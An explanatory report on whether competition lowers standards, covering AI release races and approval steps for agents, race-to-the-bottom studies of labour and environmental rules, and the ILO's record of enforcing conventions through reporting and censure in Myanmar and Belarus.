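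Anthropic's revenue figures can't show whether refusing the department's terms cost it business, because nobody can observe what it would have earned had it accepted them. Annualised revenue rose from $9 billion in late 2025 to over $19 billion on 5 March, but the government had announced its ban only six days earlier, so nearly all of that growth must have come before the ban. A company growing that fast could also lose a billion dollars of business and still report record revenue.

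A better test would be to offer customers the same agent with and without an approval step, at different prices, and count how many buy each version. Some users switch approval prompts off, which suggests that some would pay to avoid the step, though they might change their minds if an agent deleted something important.

The growing use of Chinese models is better evidence of what buyers want. In the November report that *The Record* covered, the Republican chairs of two House committees wrote that American companies choose Chinese models with downloadable weights because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. Their examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, the coding tool involved in the PocketOS deletion. The chairs consider using these models a security risk and want to bar them from federal contract work.

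This shows that many buyers care about price, but not that they would refuse to pay for safety. A customer may choose a model that costs a fifth as much as another, even if they would have paid 5% more for a safer version of either. Some companies may also feel safer running a model on their own servers, where they control the data. When a toolmaker picks the model, the people who use the tool may have no say.

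### When competition speeds up a release

Customer behaviour also determines how much a company gains by releasing first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, models two identical companies that each have a new AI product and two periods in which to sell it. Neither company knows at first whether its product is safe. Each can release immediately, which reveals the answer to everyone, or test privately and decide in the second period whether to release. If an unsafe product causes a disaster, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A company that releases a safe product first keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters.

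The simplest case has perfect tests. Suppose a safe product earns 1 in each period, an unsafe one costs the company 1, and the chance that a product is unsafe is 55%. Both periods count equally. A company that releases alone in the first period can expect to lose:

0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.10

Since testing would reveal the same information without the loss, the two companies together do best if both wait. But each also has something to gain from being first:

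gain from being first = chance that both products are safe × (first company's later share − ½)

If this gain exceeds 0.10, each company releases early whatever the other does. Between 0.05 and 0.10, each releases early only if it expects the other to, because two companies that release together share the market and each bear half the loss. Choi and colleagues attribute the race in this middle range to a fear of missing out. Below 0.05, both wait.

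The table applies their formulas to these numbers. Two products with the same flaws are either both safe or both unsafe, so the chance that both are safe is 45%. If their flaws are unrelated, the chance is about 20%.

| First company's later share | Products have the same flaws | Products have unrelated flaws |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | Gain 0.045: both wait | Gain 0.020: both wait |
| **70%** | Gain 0.090: both wait or both release early | Gain 0.041: both wait |
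| **90%** | Gain 0.180: both release early | Gain 0.081: both wait or both release early |

Two companies are more likely to race if their products are similar, because they are more likely to end up competing, and a head start helps only if they compete. If one company's product turns out to be unsafe, the other gets the market to itself with or without a head start. Many AI products now depend on a few similar models, so this could matter in practice.

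Competition can instead delay releases when tests are poor. If the products share their flaws, a company can learn more by watching its rival's release than by testing, so it may wait for the rival to take the risk. Sometimes neither releases early, even though their combined profits would be higher if they did. Choi and colleagues call this "insufficient entry", but they find that it is the best outcome for the public when a disaster would do enough harm and the two periods count about equally.

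The effect of competition therefore depends on how dangerous the products are. In the example, where liability equals the profit from a safe product, competition tends to cause early release when the danger is slightly above 50% and waiting when it is higher. Above about 73%, no company releases early, with or without competition. These percentages are high because the assumed liability is low. If a disaster cost the company nine times its profit from a safe product, an early release would lose money on average once the danger exceeded 10%.

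Choi and colleagues compare two companies that decide separately with the same two deciding together. Their result doesn't show whether five developers would be more reckless than two. The main model also leaves out price competition and spending on safety, so it applies to a testing delay much better than to an approval step.

Whether restraint costs market share depends mostly on how much a company gains by releasing first, and the evidence on that is mixed. OpenAI released ChatGPT well before its rivals had comparable products, yet by Menlo's estimate its share of business spending fell by almost half in two years. That suggests a company can release later and still do well. But an agent that has learned a customer's habits is harder to replace than a chatbot, so the advantage of being first may grow. Choi and colleagues suggest public support for open-weight models, partly because such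 models make switching cheaper. The House chairs also want to build up American open models, though their concern is dependence on China.

### Delay, refusal and added safeguards

Restraint can cost a company money in several ways, and routine monitoring may cost more than a delayed release or a refused customer. A hypothetical seller earns 100 a month and spends 40 of it on computing. If a better model would bring in another 10 a month, releasing it six weeks late costs 15 once, provided the customers are still there when it arrives. Refusing a customer that pays 0.5 a month costs 6 a year. If the seller monitored everything it did and this added 20% to its computing bill, the overhead reported at OpenAI, monitoring would cost 8 a month, or 96 a year. An approval step might use almost no computing, but it takes up the customer's time every day.

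This calculation doesn't account for retaliation. Few customers can punish a company the way the government punished Anthropic, so the dispute is a poor guide to what a company would lose by refusing an ordinary buyer.

A rule that bound every seller would reduce these costs by different amounts. If all sellers had to test for six more weeks, customers couldn't switch to a faster one, and most of the revenue would be delayed rather than lost to a rival. If all sellers had to refuse a use, none would lose the customer to another, but each would still forgo the income. The monitoring would still cost 8 a month. Sellers could raise prices to cover this without losing customers to one another, but the increase would give some customers another reason to download a cheaper model from a country without the rule.

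## Does competition between countries lower labour and environmental standards?

A government that expects a rule to drive business abroad may decide against it, or pass it and rarely enforce it. The French statesman Jacques Necker set out this basic logic in 1788, as Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022) recount in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*. Researchers could only start testing it properly in the mid-2000s, once they had yearly records of how well many countries respected workers' rights in practice.

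The Rana Plaza clothing factory in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,136 workers. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren (2023) report that some commentators blamed the low safety standards on competition for Western companies' orders. Bangladesh then enforced its safety rules more strictly, and one commentator wrote that Western companies were placing orders in Vietnam, Indonesia and Cambodia instead.

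If so, Bangladesh lost business because it was strict. A race to the bottom would also require governments to respond by lowering their standards, for example if Cambodia cut its inspections to win the orders or Bangladesh cut its own to win them back. Most of the research tests whether governments respond this way.

### How researchers test for a race

Researchers score each country's standards every year. For each country, they average its competitors' scores, giving more weight to the most important ones, and check whether the country's own score tends to move with that average.

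In an invented example, country A competes with B and C, whose standards both score 20. B then falls to 16 and C rises to 24. If B has three quarters of the weight, the competitors' average falls to 18, and a race to the bottom would lead A to lower its standards. If C has three quarters of the weight, the average rises to 22. The answer can therefore depend on how researchers decide which countries compete most closely.

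Standards can also fall in many countries at once for reasons unrelated to competition. For example, a worldwide recession might lead every government to cut inspections. Researchers account for such shared causes by including factors like income, growth and democracy in their analyses, and by comparing each country with its own past.

Influence that runs both ways is harder to deal with. If countries A and B follow each other, their scores move together, but we can't tell from this how closely either follows the other. One common solution is to use only the changes in B's score that A is unlikely to have caused, such as those that accompany a more left-wing government in B.

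Even a link that survives all this is consistent with a race to the top as well as a race to the bottom. If country A's standards move 4 points whenever country B's move 10 in the same direction, the estimated link is 0.4 whether standards are rising or falling. The link could even arise without competition for business, if workers in A see better conditions in B and demand the same at home. To establish a race to the bottom, researchers must also show that standards are falling, or that countries follow each other down more readily than up.

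### The same records, two answers

Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that their labour standards move together. They were studying competition for foreign investment, in which governments relax standards to attract companies. An earlier working paper version, *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?* (Davies and Vadlamannati, 2011), covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and sets out the method and the size of the effects.

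The scores in the working paper come from an index that tracks 37 kinds of violation of union and bargaining rights. A higher score means better protection. The index leaves out wages and safety, so it would not have covered most of what went wrong at Rana Plaza. Davies and Vadlamannati gave larger economies more weight because large economies attract more investment and their rivals probably watch them more closely.

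If every other country's score fell by one point, a country would lower its own by an estimated 0.41 points. A fairly typical drop elsewhere, of 2.4 points, would lower a country's score by about one point, or 3.8% of the average. With other ways of weighting competitors, the effect ranges from 2.5% to 6.1% of the average.

Because 0.41 is less than 1, each round of responses is smaller than the one before. If something pushed every country down by one point, their responses to one another would lower them by a further 0.41 points, then 0.17, and so on, for a total fall of about 1.7 points within the year. Cuts can carry over into later years, so the eventual fall could be larger. On these numbers, competition makes a decline worse, but the effect is milder than a race that stops only at zero.

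Davies and Vadlamannati call this a race to the bottom because both laws and practices got worse over the period. They allow for shared causes by assuming that these change steadily from year to year, so a shock that hit many countries in a single year could look like countries copying each other.

The usual way to account for shared causes is to adjust for each year separately. When Davies and Vadlamannati did that, their estimate for the overall index changed from 0.41 to −5.8, which would mean that countries move their standards sharply in the opposite direction from their competitors. They attribute the change to the way the competitors' average is calculated. Because it excludes the country itself, a country with high standards automatically faces a lower average than a country with low standards does. That explanation is reasonable, and −5.8 is hard to believe as a measure of how governments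 behave. But without the yearly adjustment, their result depends on the assumption that shared causes changed smoothly.

Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no race to the bottom in records of union rights from the same source and years, nor in a second set that runs to 2010. They studied competition for export sales, counting two countries as competitors if they sold similar products and giving more weight to the one that sold more. Cambodia therefore has more reason to watch China than China has to watch Cambodia. Some earlier research had used product categories so broad that wood and steel counted as the same kind of export.

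They also kept only the cases in which competitors' practices had worsened overall since the previous year, because the race-to-the-bottom theory makes no prediction about the others. The table gives their main estimates, with standard errors (a measure of uncertainty) in brackets.

| Records of union rights in practice | Countries and years | Allowing for the country's own standards a year earlier | Without that allowance |
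|---|---|---|---|
| **Collective Labor Rights** | 137, 1985–2002 | 0.004 (0.025) | 0.001 (0.026) |
| **WorkR** | 144, 1994–2010 | −0.025 (0.060) | −0.049 (0.094) |

A race would make all four numbers clearly positive. All four are smaller than their standard errors, and the two from the newer records are negative. They can't be compared directly with 0.41 because the weights in this test don't add up to one. The result held when Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi looked only at low- and middle-income countries, left out democracies, or ignored how much each country sold. One of their many variations gave weak evidence of a race, but it used very broad product categories.

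Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi also looked for a regulatory chill, in which competition stops standards from rising without making them fall. Nobody can directly observe a rule that a government decided not to adopt. But if governments are holding back because of their competitors, they should raise their standards once those competitors raise theirs. The researchers found no evidence of this either.

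Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi's test is the better one for a race to the bottom, because it isolates the downward moves. But it doesn't refute Davies and Vadlamannati, since governments may well weaken union rights to attract a factory even if they don't do so to help existing exporters. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi say that competition for investment needs its own analysis. Applying their method to investment could settle much of the disagreement.

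### Why it matters how alike the competitors are

In Im and McLaren's model, trade can raise standards and still set off something like a race to the bottom. Better working conditions make a job more pleasant but raise the employer's costs, so wages fall. Each government chooses the balance between conditions and wages that best suits its own workers.

A closed economy bears the whole cost of better working conditions, so improving them by 1% lowers wages by 1%. Opening to trade raises incomes, and better-paid workers care more about their conditions. It also passes part of the cost to foreigners, who pay more for the country's exports. For both reasons, the government chooses stricter standards than it would without trade.

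The effect of each additional country depends on its workers' skills. Countries whose workers have different skills raise incomes again, and standards improve further. Countries whose workers have the same skills compete for the same work, which pushes wages down and makes it easier for employers to leave a country that improves conditions.

The table applies the model's formulas to one rich country and a growing number of identical poorer ones. It assumes that all countries are the same size, work in the rich country can partly replace work in the poorer ones, and working conditions do not change as countries join.

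| Poorer countries trading with the rich one | Wage in each poorer country | Wage lost if one of them improves conditions by 1% |
|---|---|---|
| **None (closed economy)** | 1.00 | 1.00% |
| **1** | 2.00 | 0.75% |
| **2** | 1.71 | 0.90% |
| **4** | 1.50 | 0.96% |
| **16** | 1.25 | 0.99% |

When the first poorer country starts to trade, its wages double and foreigners bear a quarter of the cost of better conditions there. Once sixteen such countries trade, three quarters of the wage gain has gone, and each country's workers bear almost the whole cost. Their governments loosen standards as each new country joins, but never below the level they would choose without trade.

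Mexico may have experienced both effects at once. In the model, China's entry into world trade should have pushed Mexican standards down, because the two countries competed for the same work, while closer ties with American supply chains should have pushed them up. Im and McLaren think the history roughly fits, but say nobody can prove causation in a case like this.

The reassuring part of the model depends on governments caring only about their own workers' welfare and ignoring lobbying by employers. It also depends on the type of standard. A companion paper, *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2021), examines bargaining rights, which workers use to claim a share of a foreign company's profit. If the company can choose from enough similar countries, these rights shrink towards nothing.

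Davies and Vadlamannati's working paper gives this idea some support. Among countries with below-median labour standards, a typical fall in the other countries' scores lowers a country's own score by 5.1%. Among countries with above-median standards, the link appears only for practices, where the effect is 0.8%. The stronger group responds slightly to the weaker one, by 1.7%, but the weaker group doesn't respond to the stronger. The competition therefore seems to be mostly between countries that already protect workers poorly. This is only a rough test of the model, because countries with equally weak standards may have different workforces.

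Im and McLaren's own data give less support to the idea of a race to the bottom. Between 1985 and 2002, foreign investment rose and bargaining rights weakened in many countries, but the countries where investment grew most didn't lose more rights than the others. For the median country, the estimated effect of more investment on rights was slightly positive and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rights tended to improve with investment where a country's competitors were nearby, which surprised Im and McLaren. The 2023 version of their paper still reported little evidence of an effect in either direction.

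Im and McLaren measured whether globalisation raises or lowers standards, while Davies and Vadlamannati measured how strongly a country responds to its competitors. Both sets of results can be true, because governments may copy one another closely even if something unrelated to trade first lowered standards.

### What buyers change and what competitors change

*Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) examined 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Those that exported to countries with strong legal protection for workers tended to have stricter labour laws themselves, a labour version of the California effect. A country's trading partners mattered more than how much it traded.

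Greenhill and colleagues think much of the pressure passes through companies. Activists, investors and consumers in rich countries can embarrass a brand over conditions at its suppliers, and the brand then makes demands of those suppliers. Local companies that hope to join the supply chain may improve too. But the link was weaker for labour practices than for labour laws.

Davies and Vadlamannati found the opposite imbalance among competitors, with practices responding more than laws. A typical decline in other countries' practices lowered a country's own by 3%. For laws, the same method gave no reliable link, though other ways of weighting competitors gave a decline of about 2%.

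A government can therefore satisfy both groups by passing a law that foreign buyers will read and letting factories ignore it. Davies and Vadlamannati call this "putting on a good face". In their data, countries that ratified two labour conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that writes and supervises them, tended to have better laws but worse practices.

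Part of the gap could come from how researchers measure practices. The index relies on reported violations, so a country can look worse because its workers have become bolder about complaining. Davies and Vadlamannati replied that if workers' expectations had been rising, laws should have improved, but the laws deteriorated. This is a fair answer for the overall trend, but it doesn't rule out the problem in particular countries.

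### American states under a shared minimum

American environmental policy resembles the arrangement that supporters of minimum AI standards want. Federal law sets minimum standards, and the states do much of the enforcing. A state that wants to attract a factory can't repeal the federal rule, but it can inspect less often.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how US states enforced federal rules on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste each year from 1985 to 2000. States clearly responded to enforcement in the states they competed with for investment. But a race to the bottom requires a state to relax enforcement when its rivals do and not follow when they tighten it. Konisky didn't find that pattern, and the political science site Good Authority took the result as a reason to doubt fears of a race to the bottom.

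Konisky has since found evidence that supports the fear. In *The Environmental Race to the Bottom, Revisited*, Konisky and Woods analysed 35 years of state enforcement of air pollution and surface mining rules, and this time found the lopsided pattern. For mining, it was stronger under Republican presidents, possibly because their administrations supervised the states less closely. If so, the strength of a shared minimum would depend on who supervises the enforcers.

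The newer result deserves more weight on air pollution because it covers more than twice as many years. It doesn't cover water or hazardous waste, so it can't replace the older findings on those. Mining may also be unusual because an existing mine can't move to another state, although a company can choose where to dig the next one.

*Regulator Attitudes and the Environmental Race to the Bottom Argument* reports a survey of state environmental managers, who were sensitive to how their decisions affected industry. This makes a race to the bottom more plausible, although an official can worry about local factories without watching what other states do.

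Competition can also affect the law itself. Many states have passed laws that bar their environmental agencies from regulating pollution more strictly than federal law requires, which makes the federal minimum a maximum in those states. Woods (2021), in *An Environmental Race to the Bottom?*, studied the timing and breadth of these laws and found that economic competition between states helped the laws spread. Amodei wants a federal AI law to set a minimum that states may exceed, and Woods's finding suggests that some states would give up that freedom to attract business.

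### How much business strict rules drive away

Governments have less reason to compete by lowering standards if strict rules drive away little business. Economists have studied this most closely for pollution, and they distinguish two claims. The pollution haven effect is that stricter rules make a country's polluting industries less competitive. The pollution haven hypothesis is that freer trade therefore causes polluting industries to gather in countries with weak rules. Research has generally found the effect, but no clear evidence for the hypothesis.

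Early studies often failed to detect the pollution haven effect, and some found that industries with high pollution-control costs exported more. Levinson and Taylor (2008), in *Unmasking the Pollution Haven Effect*, explain how that could happen. Foreign competition may drive the dirtiest producers in a sector out of business. The remaining producers are cleaner and spend less on pollution control, so a sector that has lost a lot of business to imports can look lightly regulated.

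Levinson and Taylor studied American trade with Canada and Mexico in 132 manufacturing sectors from 1977 to 1986. They measured regulation by each sector's spending on pollution control as a share of its value added. To correct for the problem with the earlier studies, they used the location of polluting industries around the United States to isolate changes in cost caused by regulation.

| Change in net imports when pollution-control costs rise by 1% | Before the correction | After it |
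|---|---|---|
| **From Mexico** | +0.2% | +0.4% |
| **From Canada** | +0.4% | +0.6% |

Pollution-control costs roughly doubled in the average sector over the decade. Levinson and Taylor attribute a change in net imports equal to about 10% of the growth in trade to this increase. American industry lost some business because of strict rules, but most of the growth in trade had other causes. The effect was larger for Canada than for Mexico, which doesn't fit the expectation that polluting industry moves mainly to poor countries.

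These figures correspond to the business that a careful seller loses in the two-seller example. They don't show how governments reacted to the loss.

### When AI would follow the same pattern

Davies and Vadlamannati studied rules that a company can escape by moving. A country's labour law covers only factories in that country, so a company that dislikes the law can build elsewhere. Rules on how developers train their models are similar, because a developer might relocate. An approval rule for AI agents is different, because it also binds foreign sellers and mainly slows down local customers.

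A government might still weaken the approval rule to help those customers compete with foreign rivals, but that is closer to the export competition Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi studied, and they found no race to the bottom there. The evidence therefore gives more reason to worry that competition will weaken rules on developers than that it will weaken an approval rule, unless sellers can credibly threaten to leave the market.

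The number of similar competitors also matters. In Im and McLaren's model, governments with few rivals have room to be strict, and few countries host leading AI developers. Many more could host a data centre or a small company that adapts other people's models. If dozens of countries could supply nearly the same AI service, each would have less to gain from strict rules on its suppliers.

Like Revesz's argument about pollution, the model doesn't cover harms that cross borders, so it offers no reassurance about the most dangerous AI models.

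If competition weakens AI standards, the labour studies suggest looking at enforcement first. A country could require approval before an agent deletes data, then never check whether companies have turned off the approval step. The pattern from labour law would carry over only if foreign governments and customers found it much easier to read the rule than to observe the agents. That seems likely, because a company's records of what its agents did are usually private. Labour researchers had reports of violations from diplomats, trade unions and the ILO, and a similar study of AI would need someone to collect equivalent reports every year.

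The effects reported in these studies are also averages. If a harm can reach anyone, one country dropping its safeguards altogether could matter more than all the others weakening theirs by 4%.

Most governments have no approval rule to weaken yet, and even Singapore's framework is only guidance, so a regulatory chill is the likelier danger for now. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi found no chill among exporters, but their test assumes that organisations such as trade unions are already pushing for better standards, so that governments will act once their competitors do. No comparable movement is pushing for approval steps, and some of the people they are meant to protect switch them off.

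## Can reporting and public censure enforce a standard? The record of the ILO

The ILO has reviewed governments' labour records in public for a century, because it has few other ways to enforce its conventions. It can't fine a country or send inspectors into its factories uninvited. Its founders wanted common standards so that a country could improve working conditions without losing business to one that didn't. *How International Labor Law Is Actually Enforced and Why It Matters* (Menashe, 2026) notes that this arrangement works only while governments believe others are complying. The ILO's reports therefore have to reassure countries that comply as well as embarrass those that don't.

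### What each step can compel

Governments, employers and workers all vote on new conventions at the ILO's yearly Conference. The table shows what happens to a convention after the vote, based mostly on the rules in the ILO constitution.

| Step | What the government is supposed to do | What the ILO can't force it to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratification** | Put the convention before parliament, or whoever else can act on it, within a year (18 months in exceptional cases) | Ratify it |
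| **Regular reports** | Describe how it applies the conventions it has ratified, with copies to employers' and workers' organisations | Report honestly, or at all |
| **Committee of Experts** | Answer the committee's requests for information | Change a law or practice that the committee criticises |
| **Conference committee** | Explain itself to other governments, employers and workers | Accept their conclusions |
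| **Complaint and Commission of Inquiry** | Hand over relevant information, and reply to the recommendations within three months | Carry out the recommendations |
| **Article 33** | Comply at last, after which it can ask for a new inquiry to confirm this | Comply, or make other members put pressure on it |

A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, so a government can avoid most of this procedure by not ratifying, and many do. The two main conventions on union rights are No. 87, on the freedom to form unions, and No. 98, on collective bargaining. Ma (2025), in *International Monitoring and Labor Rights*, counted each country once per year from 1985 to 2012 and found that the country had ratified both conventions in only about half of these cases.

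The constitution calls for yearly reports, but in practice the ILO asks for them every three years on its most important conventions and every six years on the others. The Committee of Experts, made up of 20 jurists, reads the reports, asks for more information and publishes observations on serious and persistent violations. The Conference committee then picks some of these cases and discusses them in front of the other members, which is the step closest to what people usually mean by naming and shaming.

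If that fails, another country that has ratified the convention can file a complaint, as can any delegate to the Conference. The Governing Body, which runs the ILO between Conferences, may then appoint a Commission of Inquiry. A government that rejects the commission's recommendations can take the dispute to the International Court of Justice, whose decision is final. If the government still doesn't comply, Article 33 lets the Governing Body recommend to the Conference whatever action it considers "wise and expedient". The Conference can ask members to cut their dealings with the country, but each member decides whether to do so.

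Since 1951, unions and employers' associations have also been able to complain to the Committee on Freedom of Association about any member, even one that has ratified neither convention. A case usually lasts two or three years. In one case about the arrest of Chinese labour activists, the government said the arrests had nothing to do with labour protests. The committee asked for the court records, and China supplied some.

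The system also depends on money from the governments it reviews. IndustriALL, a global federation of industrial unions, warns in *ILO Financial Crisis Workers Rights Under Threat* (2026) that member states have fallen behind on their contributions. The ILO required no regular reports in 2026 while it prepared a new system, though it still wanted reports on cases its committees had singled out. The ILO's *The Future of Reporting* (2026) explains that from 2027 governments will report on whole subjects, such as forced labour, and other governments will be able to read the answers unless the sender restricts access.

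### What the reports change

Koliev, Sommerer and Tallberg (2021), in *Compliance without coercion*, studied how governments responded to ILO reports from 1989 to 2011. They found lasting improvements in labour rights, especially where restrictions had been severe. Some governments responded fairly quickly, while others improved after repeated reports over a longer period. The effect was stronger in democracies, in countries with more resources and in countries with many active labour organisations.

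Active shaming on top of the report made no difference. The report itself may prompt most of the response, or the ILO may shame the most stubborn governments, which would hide any effect of shaming. A country's dependence on the world economy made no difference either, so fear of losing trade probably wasn't the main reason governments responded.

Other research is less consistent. Ma lists a 2018 study by Koliev and Lebovic among those that found better labour standards after ILO monitoring, but cites others that found ILO conventions did little for workers or even worsened their treatment. Ma thinks researchers disagree partly because they haven't separated reports based on governments' own accounts from those prompted by a complaint, and because they have tended to treat better laws and better treatment at work as the same thing.

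To separate them, Ma collected records for 177 countries from 1985 to 2012, scored on an index like the one Davies and Vadlamannati used, with 21 items on law and 16 on practice. Ma first compared countries that ratified both union conventions, and so came under the Committee of Experts' review, with similar countries that hadn't. Laws improved over the next few years by about as much as if a country had stopped excluding industrial workers from unions, but from the fourth year the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Practices showed no clear change at any point.

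Complaints had a broader effect. Ma counted the new reports that the Committee on Freedom of Association issued on each country and compared them with the change in the country's scores a year later. The table gives the estimated effect of one more report, with standard errors in brackets.

| What the estimate covers | Law | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| **1985–2012, without adjusting for income, democracy and similar factors** | 0.027 (0.035) | 0.118 (0.028) |
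| **1985–2012, with those adjustments** | 0.070 (0.032) | 0.113 (0.039) |
| **The same adjustments, leaving out 2003–2012** | 0.151 (0.048) | 0.126 (0.062) |

The estimates for practice hardly change from row to row, while those for law depend heavily on the method. On this index, a general ban on unions counts for 10 points, and a rule that workers need official permission to join one counts for 1. The average country faced about six complaints over the 28 years. If each complaint led to one report a year for two and a half years, the country would have received about 15 reports. By the middle row's estimates, those reports would have raised its score for law by about 1 point and its score for practice by about 1.7. This improvement is real but slow, and far smaller than the 10 points a general ban counts for.

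Ma's explanation is that a government under expert review can satisfy the experts by changing a law, because the experts have little other evidence to check. Unions and employers' associations know what happens at work and have a reason to be accurate if they want the ILO to believe them next time. The committee has closed fewer than 5% of its more than 3,000 complaints for lack of evidence. The contrast is only partial, because unions and employers also receive copies of the regular reports, and Menashe lists their continuous involvement among the features of the regular procedure.

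Ma's results are also more compatible with those of Koliev and colleagues than they first seem. Ma measured what happens when a country comes under expert review, whether or not it has done anything wrong. Koliev and colleagues studied how governments behave after the ILO has identified them as violators and, according to Ma, didn't separate law from practice.

### Would these countries have improved anyway?

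Countries that ratify a convention may already want to follow it. Suppose that 50 of 100 countries are planning reforms worth 4 points and the other 50 are planning none. If 40 of the reformers ratify, along with 10 of the others, then:

average improvement with ratification = (40 × 4) ÷ 50 = 3.2

average improvement without it = (10 × 4) ÷ 50 = 0.8

The countries that ratified improved by 2.4 points more, even though ratifying changed nothing.

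Ma deals with this by comparing countries that had similar incomes, trade, democracy, human rights records and earlier labour scores. The results held after Ma removed the countries with the best labour rights. But a new government that wants to help unions may both ratify a convention and change the law, and none of the characteristics Ma compared would reveal its plans in advance. Only 23 countries came under review during the period, so a few such governments could account for much of the effect.

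Complaints have a different selection problem, because unions have to be free and organised enough to make them. This is one reason so many cases come from Latin America, although Ma's estimates were similar without that region. Timing is harder to rule out as an explanation. If unions complain after an unusually bad year, the next year will often look better whether or not the ILO writes a report. A better test would compare countries that had equally bad years, some where unions complained and some where they didn't.

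A country's competitors also influence whether it ratifies. Baccini and Koenig-Archibugi found in 2014 that states were more likely to ratify ILO conventions once their economic partners had done so. Ma attributes this to less fear of losing investment and export sales. This is encouraging for efforts to build a common minimum standard one country at a time, but governments may still not enforce the conventions they ratify.

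### Myanmar, 2000 to 2013

The ILO has used Article 33 only three times, first against Myanmar. In 1998 a Commission of Inquiry reported that the country's army was forcing large numbers of civilians to carry its supplies and build roads. On 14 June 2000 the Conference called on governments, employers and unions to review their dealings with Myanmar, so that none of them would help forced labour to continue.

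The military government had banned forced labour by order in 1999 and tightened the order in October 2000, a month before the ILO's measures took effect. It let the ILO station a liaison officer in the country in 2002. In 2007 it agreed to a procedure that let victims complain through the ILO's office without fear of punishment. A 2012 law replaced the colonial-era acts that officials had used to demand labour. The Conference suspended its measures that June and ended them a year later. Forced labour had declined by then, but the army had not completely stopped using it.

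The ILO's influence is easiest to see in the details of the reforms. It had asked Myanmar to repeal the old laws, and its own office ran the complaints procedure. But the biggest changes came after the generals handed power to a nominally civilian government in 2011, which had its own reasons to reform and also wanted Western countries to lift their sanctions. The European Union had withdrawn trade preferences over forced labour in 1997, three years before the ILO acted, and the United States banned imports from Myanmar in 2003. Because these pressures overlapped, nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. The ILO probably influenced the form of the reforms more than their timing.

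### Belarus since 2023

In Belarus the dispute was about the right to form independent unions. The International Trade Union Confederation, quoted in Scoop's *This Year’s International Labour Conference (ILC) At The ILO*, said the government had ignored a Commission of Inquiry's recommendations for 18 years. Salidarnast, an organisation of exiled Belarusian trade unionists, reports in *The ILC adopted a resolution on Belarus* that the Conference adopted a resolution under Article 33 in June 2023, by 301 votes to 54 with 108 abstentions. The resolution called on the government to release union leaders and activists and drop all charges against them. Delegates also asked other countries' governments and parliaments to put pressure on Belarus.

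The Belarusian government denies any violations and has refused to deal with the ILO's special envoy. The ILO's *Follow-up to the resolution concerning the measures recommended by the Governing Body* (2025), a paper for its March 2025 meeting, recorded that Belarus had once again sent no new information. Salidarnast's *The ILO Governing Body calls on Belarus to cooperate* reports that the Governing Body repeated its criticism a year later by 40 votes to 2, with 8 abstentions. Aliaksandr Yarashuk, who leads the country's dissolved union federation and sits on the Governing Body, told that meeting that 20 members of independent unions were still in detention. IndustriALL reported in June that Belarus was still refusing to let independent doctors visit the detainees.

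The government has freed some prisoners, including Yarashuk and another union leader, Henadz Fiadynich. The Governing Body noted the two men's release in November 2025, according to Charter 97 (2025). But the authorities had confiscated both men's passports and stopped their pensions. EEAS's *ILC114* (2026), a statement from the European Union's diplomatic service, welcomed the release of 250 political prisoners but counted almost 850 people still held on political grounds.

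The ILO deserves little of the credit for these releases. Belarus freed Yarashuk and Fiadynich among 52 prisoners in September 2025, after talks with an American envoy, and the United States eased sanctions on the Belarusian state airline at the same time. Years of ILO criticism may have helped get union leaders included. Maksim Pazniakou, who leads one of the unions, told IndustriALL that international solidarity "really works". But the releases were a fairly small concession, because the government could free individuals without letting their unions operate again. Bart (2026) wrote in November, in *Belarusian trade union representatives discuss implementation of ILO Article 33 in Oslo*, that nothing fundamental had changed inside the country.

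### Myanmar again

Myanmar's army seized power in 2021, and on 5 June 2025 the Conference used Article 33 against the country a second time, over forced labour and union rights. According to Newswav's *Myanmar junta rejects UN labour resolution as politically driven*, the resolution is more specific than the request in 2000. It asks governments, employers and workers to review any supplies of military equipment and jet fuel, and any transfers of money to the military authorities. Two days later, The Star's *Myanmar junta says UN labour resolution politically motivated* (2025) reported that the military had called it "politically motivated".

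The resolution's effect then depended largely on other countries. Fortify Rights, a human rights group, called it a clear roadmap but warned that "words are not enough" in *International Labour Organization governing body adopts landmark measures to address abuses* (2025). A year later, the European Union said in the EEAS's *ILC114* statement on Myanmar that work was continuing to get a confidential monitoring mechanism running.

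Complaints have also continued. *Myanmar labour union files ILO complaint over junta’s tax and remittance demands* (Aung Naing, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the country's union confederation had complained about a rule requiring migrant workers to send home 25% of their wages. The ILO plans to discuss the complaint in February 2027. Nothing reported by late 2026 suggests that the resolution has changed how the military treats workers, although 17 months is short compared with the dozen years the first case took.

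### When censure works

The three Article 33 cases make the ILO look weaker than it is. A government reaches that stage only after ignoring every earlier one, so governments that respond to criticism never get there. The studies by Ma and by Koliev and colleagues cover a much wider range of countries and suggest that censure can help where voters, journalists and unions are free to use a report against their own government, unlike in Belarus, where a union leader who tries to do so may go to prison.

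Censure also works better against some types of violation than others. A government can easily fix a badly written law, but stopping abuse at work takes inspectors, money and people willing to report what they see. Censure is weakest against violations that help a government stay in power, such as banning independent unions, because giving way would hurt the government more than the embarrassment does. Koliev and colleagues accept that tougher enforcement may still be important where countries have strong incentives to break their promises.

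Even in good cases, improvement is slow. Reports are due every three years, so a government that starts breaking a convention just after filing its report may not have to account for the breach in a regular report for almost three years. A complaint can start sooner but then takes two or three years. Such delay is tolerable when a labour code has had a gap for decades, but much less so when workers are in prison or forced labour.

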